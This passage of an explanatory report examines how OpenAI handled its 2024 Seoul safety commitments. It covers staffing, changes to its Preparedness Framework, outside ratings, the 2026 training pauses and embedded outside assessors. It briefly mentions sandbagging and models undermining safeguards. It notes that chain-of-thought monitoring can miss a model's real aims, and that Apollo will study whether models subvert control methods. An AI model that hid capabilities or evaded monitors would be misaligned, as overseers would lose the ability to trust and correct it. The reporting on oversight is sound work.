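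Salib acknowledged that the power struggle of November 2023 might have looked like pure corporate politics at the time, but he thought the new departures made that explanation harder to believe.

Sutskever's departure fits that explanation well. Someone who had tried and failed to remove his chief executive would probably leave any company, whatever its approach to safety. When he left, Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI. He then founded a competitor, so he evidently did not think OpenAI was the best place for him.

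Leike fits Salib's account much better. He had no seat on the board, stayed another six months and said plainly that he was leaving over the company's priorities. Even so, politics and neglect of safety can go together. Sutskever's loss of influence after November, for instance, reportedly worsened the team's compute shortage. Goldman offers another partial explanation. Since ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI had hired hundreds of people, many from product, sales and marketing, while earlier employees had come from AI research or safety. Such hiring can shift a company towards products without anyone deciding to abandon safety.

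The people involved disagree over what the November struggle was about. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board afterwards, answered Toner and McCauley in The Economist. They cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had examined more than 30,000 documents and found that Altman's dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". They also said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who both now run rival companies, were more critical of him. Sutskever's memos accused Altman of lying, and Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, wrote in private notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself", according to Tech Brew.

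Salib's case is weaker if the quarrel was about Altman's honesty rather than safety. But that would do little to make OpenAI's signature more credible, because a voluntary commitment depends on the people who make it keeping their word.

### The Johansson dispute

A dispute over one of ChatGPT's voices, unrelated to safety, added to the distrust of OpenAI that week. On Monday 20 May the actor Scarlett Johansson said that OpenAI had twice asked her to voice ChatGPT and that she had refused. She said she was "shocked" that one of its voices, Sky, sounded "eerily similar" to her own. Altman had posted the word "her" around the launch of GPT-4o, an apparent reference to the 2013 film *Her*, in which Johansson voices an AI system. OpenAI denied imitating her and withdrew the voice.

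Transformer called the dispute the talk of the town. Kahn and Waite both cited it as another reason to doubt OpenAI's public statements. But the facts turned out to be less damning than they first looked. Transformer reported that the Washington Post had spoken to the agent of the actress who recorded Sky. The Post found that OpenAI had hired the actress months before Altman contacted Johansson, and had never mentioned Johansson or the film to her. Transformer noted that OpenAI might still have picked her for her resemblance to Johansson.

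The dispute probably affected the public's view of OpenAI during the summit more than the compute pledge did. But it is much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI would keep the commitments it signed, because it involved no safety promise. The argument from the compute pledge is just as strong without it.

### The complaint about Bletchley

Other signatories also had awkward records. After the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the British government told Parliament that it welcomed companies' commitments to let its new AI Safety Institute test their frontier models before release. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, Politico reported in late April 2024 that Google DeepMind had given the institute this access, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving the institute time to test it. Jack Clark,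 an Anthropic co-founder, called such testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

It is unclear whether the companies broke a promise. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the statement published at Bletchley, opens with softer language than a promise, saying that governments and companies "recognised the importance" of working together. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, given the problems with access, a spokesperson said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

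The complaint makes it harder to single out OpenAI, since Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded over safety concerns, faced the same accusation. It also supports Toner and McCauley's view that the weakness is self-regulation itself. The Seoul commitments did improve on Bletchley in one respect, because the companies signed a detailed public text, which makes it harder to dispute whether they had promised anything.

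Access to models before release was still voluntary more than two years later. Semafor reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute in September 2026. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra days before, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

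## What OpenAI did after signing

The Seoul commitments set a deadline for only one promise, which was that each company would publish a safety framework by the summit in France in early 2025. OpenAI had published its own in December 2023, five months before it signed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, still had no published framework in late 2025. But because OpenAI's framework predates the summit, it is weak evidence that signing changed anything. OpenAI's record is more informative on the companies' promises to set thresholds, keep to them, provide enough resources and report publicly.

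### OpenAI's own account before Paris

Shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025, OpenAI reported its progress in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*. The "Medium" rule for releases was still in force, and a similar rule let OpenAI continue developing a model only if its risk scored "high" or lower. A board committee, announced in the same month as the Seoul summit, could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with any safety concerns.

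OpenAI made its clearest progress on government testing. In August 2024 it announced an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, which then tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1 models along with its British counterpart. This largely answered the complaint that OpenAI had not given the British institute access after Bletchley.

OpenAI released some products before publishing their system cards, which describe a model's tests and limitations. It released GPT-4o in May 2024 but didn't publish the card until August. It also promised a card for its "deep research" tool before widening access, so the first users had the tool without one. The commitments set no deadline for public reporting, so neither delay broke them, but the GPT-4o card came too late to help anyone who might have objected to the release.

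OpenAI chose what to include in the update, and it included a clean-energy hackathon and a telephone version of ChatGPT but no figures for safety staff or compute. Readers therefore can't use the update to judge whether resources were "sufficient".

### How OpenAI changed its thresholds

OpenAI had promised a revised Preparedness Framework, and it published the second version in April 2025.

| | First version, December 2023 | Second version, April 2025 |
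|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Risk score with safeguards must be "medium" or lower | At High capability, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Developing it further | Risk score with safeguards must be "high" or lower | At Critical capability, safeguards must do the same during development |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Not tracked |
| Unforeseen kinds of risk | A dedicated workstream to find them | No equivalent |

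OpenAI cited the "Medium" rule on the day it signed in Seoul and replaced it eleven months later. The new rule is harder to check because someone has to decide what counts as sufficient, and under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership still makes that decision. The difference may be small in practice, since OpenAI also did the scoring under the old rule.

Other changes loosened the framework more plainly. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion and dropped the workstream for new risks. It also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it said so publicly and judged that overall risk would not rise much. Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies measure themselves against one another, one company's lower standards can lead the others to lower theirs.

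The second version covered the risk of AI systems acting on their own in more detail. OpenAI divided it into narrower risks, including "sandbagging", where a model hides what it can do, and the undermining of safeguards. This was an improvement, though setting limits for these risks is harder than naming them.

None of these changes broke the commitments, which let companies change their approach if they announce and explain it. Bloomberg Government reported that by December 2025, OpenAI was assuming its new models could pose a "high" risk. It had become routine to ask, for each release, whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough.

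In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. The California law matters more than any of OpenAI's own revisions because it allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own published framework. But OpenAI still writes the framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Those extra practices probably remain voluntary.

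### What independent reviewers found

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories soon after the Paris deadline. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise, and it gave its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic. It called every company's thresholds vague and incomplete, but credited OpenAI with addressing serious dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

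Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research group SaferAI, assessed 12 published frameworks in much more detail, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers split the initial scoring, rating each framework from 0 to 100% on each criterion, and two more checked the scores for consistency. The "best provisions" column below shows what a company would score if, for each criterion, it copied the strongest provision among the 12 frameworks.

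| | OpenAI | Median | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 35% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 33% | 18% | 54% |

OpenAI came second, one point behind Anthropic. It did well for its advisory group and for a board committee that can reverse decisions. Its main failings were these:

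- OpenAI's leadership can make decisions without the advisory group, and has the final say on how much remaining risk to accept.
- The framework makes no provision for internal audit, and outside audits do not cover whether OpenAI follows it.
- OpenAI does not commit to alerting anyone outside the company if a model reaches a Critical capability.
- There is a whistleblowing policy, but no promise to protect people who use it from retaliation.

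Only Anthropic promised in its framework not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns, although after May 2024 OpenAI had more reason than any other company to make that promise.

SaferAI deliberately set a higher standard than anything the companies signed, and the researchers scored what the frameworks contain without checking whether companies follow them. OpenAI's score of 33% therefore does not measure what share of its Seoul promises it kept. The companies did agree in Seoul that it should be possible to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, yet all 12 scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could verify.

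In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers assessed safety practice more broadly and gave OpenAI a C. They said that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) said that company frameworks were getting fuller but had "weak teeth".

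OpenAI did far better on an older set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that the White House secured from AI companies in 2023. These covered subjects such as security testing, watermarking and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies against 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, compared with an average of 54%.

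That result cannot settle the argument about Seoul. None of the 30 indicators covers whether a company has set a limit at which it would stop development, which is the most important of the Seoul promises. The researchers also used only what companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, leaving out leaks and press reports. This was reasonable because it treated every company alike, but it meant that Fortune's reporting on the compute shortage could not count against OpenAI, even on the indicator for advancing AI safety research. Companies that publish a lot will score better on such a test than companies that do careful work in private.

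### Staff and teams after May 2024

OpenAI's resources for safety are harder to track, and most of the public evidence is about staffing. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that about 16 of the roughly 30 staff who had worked on AGI safety remained (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Those who had left included John Schulman, the co-founder once expected to take over Superalignment. Kokotajlo described people "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products, though he could not speak for all of them.

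An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", but did not dispute Kokotajlo's numbers or offer others. Kokotajlo had left in April, so he was partly relying on what former colleagues told him. He also said that some of the remaining Superalignment researchers had moved to teams where they could do similar work, which supports OpenAI's account of the reorganisation. His figures cover only staff working on long-term safety, not those working on the safety of current products.

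In October 2024 OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. Its senior adviser, Miles Brundage, resigned after more than six years. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", but added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He left largely to publish more freely and expected OpenAI to keep investing in safety culture, so his departure is weaker evidence than Leike's that the company neglected safety.

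Some of the AGI Readiness team's projects went to Joshua Achiam's mission alignment team, which Altman had announced that September. OpenAI later disbanded that team too and moved its seven members elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became "chief futurist". The team's job was to promote OpenAI's mission, so closing it did not necessarily reduce technical safety research.

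None of these closures broke the commitments, but after so many reorganisations, outsiders can't easily tell who at OpenAI is responsible for preparing for AGI. A disputed report says OpenAI also closed its Preparedness team. If it is correct, that closure would matter more than the others, because the team measured the dangerous capabilities on which the thresholds depend.

### The pauses of 2026

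OpenAI's conduct in the second half of 2026 is the best evidence in its favour. In July it had a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI also found early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

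On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Altman and Brockman had told Leike in 2024 that they would accept later releases, and in this case OpenAI did slow down, partly because of one of its own thresholds.

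The same announcement partly confirms Leike's criticism, which listed monitoring among the neglected subjects. OpenAI acknowledged that before the incident it had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. It now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the work. The new monitoring system relies partly on models' written reasoning, which does not always reflect their real aims. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said that OpenAI had designed its training to reduce this problem, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

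OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the model activity it covers. This figure is unrelated to the company's 2023 compute pledge, since it covers the supervision of current models and is not a share of OpenAI's total compute.

Public reporting improved as well. In September OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents and introduced a new internal process for reporting problems (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). Days later, a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The August safeguards had not been enough, although OpenAI was still putting some of them in place.

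During the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, meaning evidence-based arguments that a risk is acceptable, as a goal. By 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had cut frontier training off from the live internet and could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before release.

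These measures go well beyond anything in the Seoul text, but OpenAI alone decides how to apply them. The company judged how dangerous Astra was, decided when to pause and when to resume, and is now revising the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, linked the rewrite to Astra's approach to the Critical threshold. OpenAI may be learning from experience or changing the rules to accommodate Astra, and outsiders need to see the new rules and the test results to know which.

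### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements to let four outside research organisations examine the company more closely: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models in training, testing and internal use try to subvert the methods used to align and control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower, six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

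This is the most direct answer yet to the complaint that nobody outside OpenAI could check its promises. The assessors work on site and can publish.

The pilot still gives outside researchers less than Altman offered in September, when he promised them "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found it much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) called the partners credible and the work valuable, but said the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a different set of promises, the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz thought that plausible.

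OpenAI agrees to the scope of each assessment, and it can redact confidential information and ask for delays before publication. None of the four announced assignments is an audit of the Preparedness Framework or of how much compute safety research receives. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so it can at least disclose that its access was limited if OpenAI keeps Apollo's staff away from something important.
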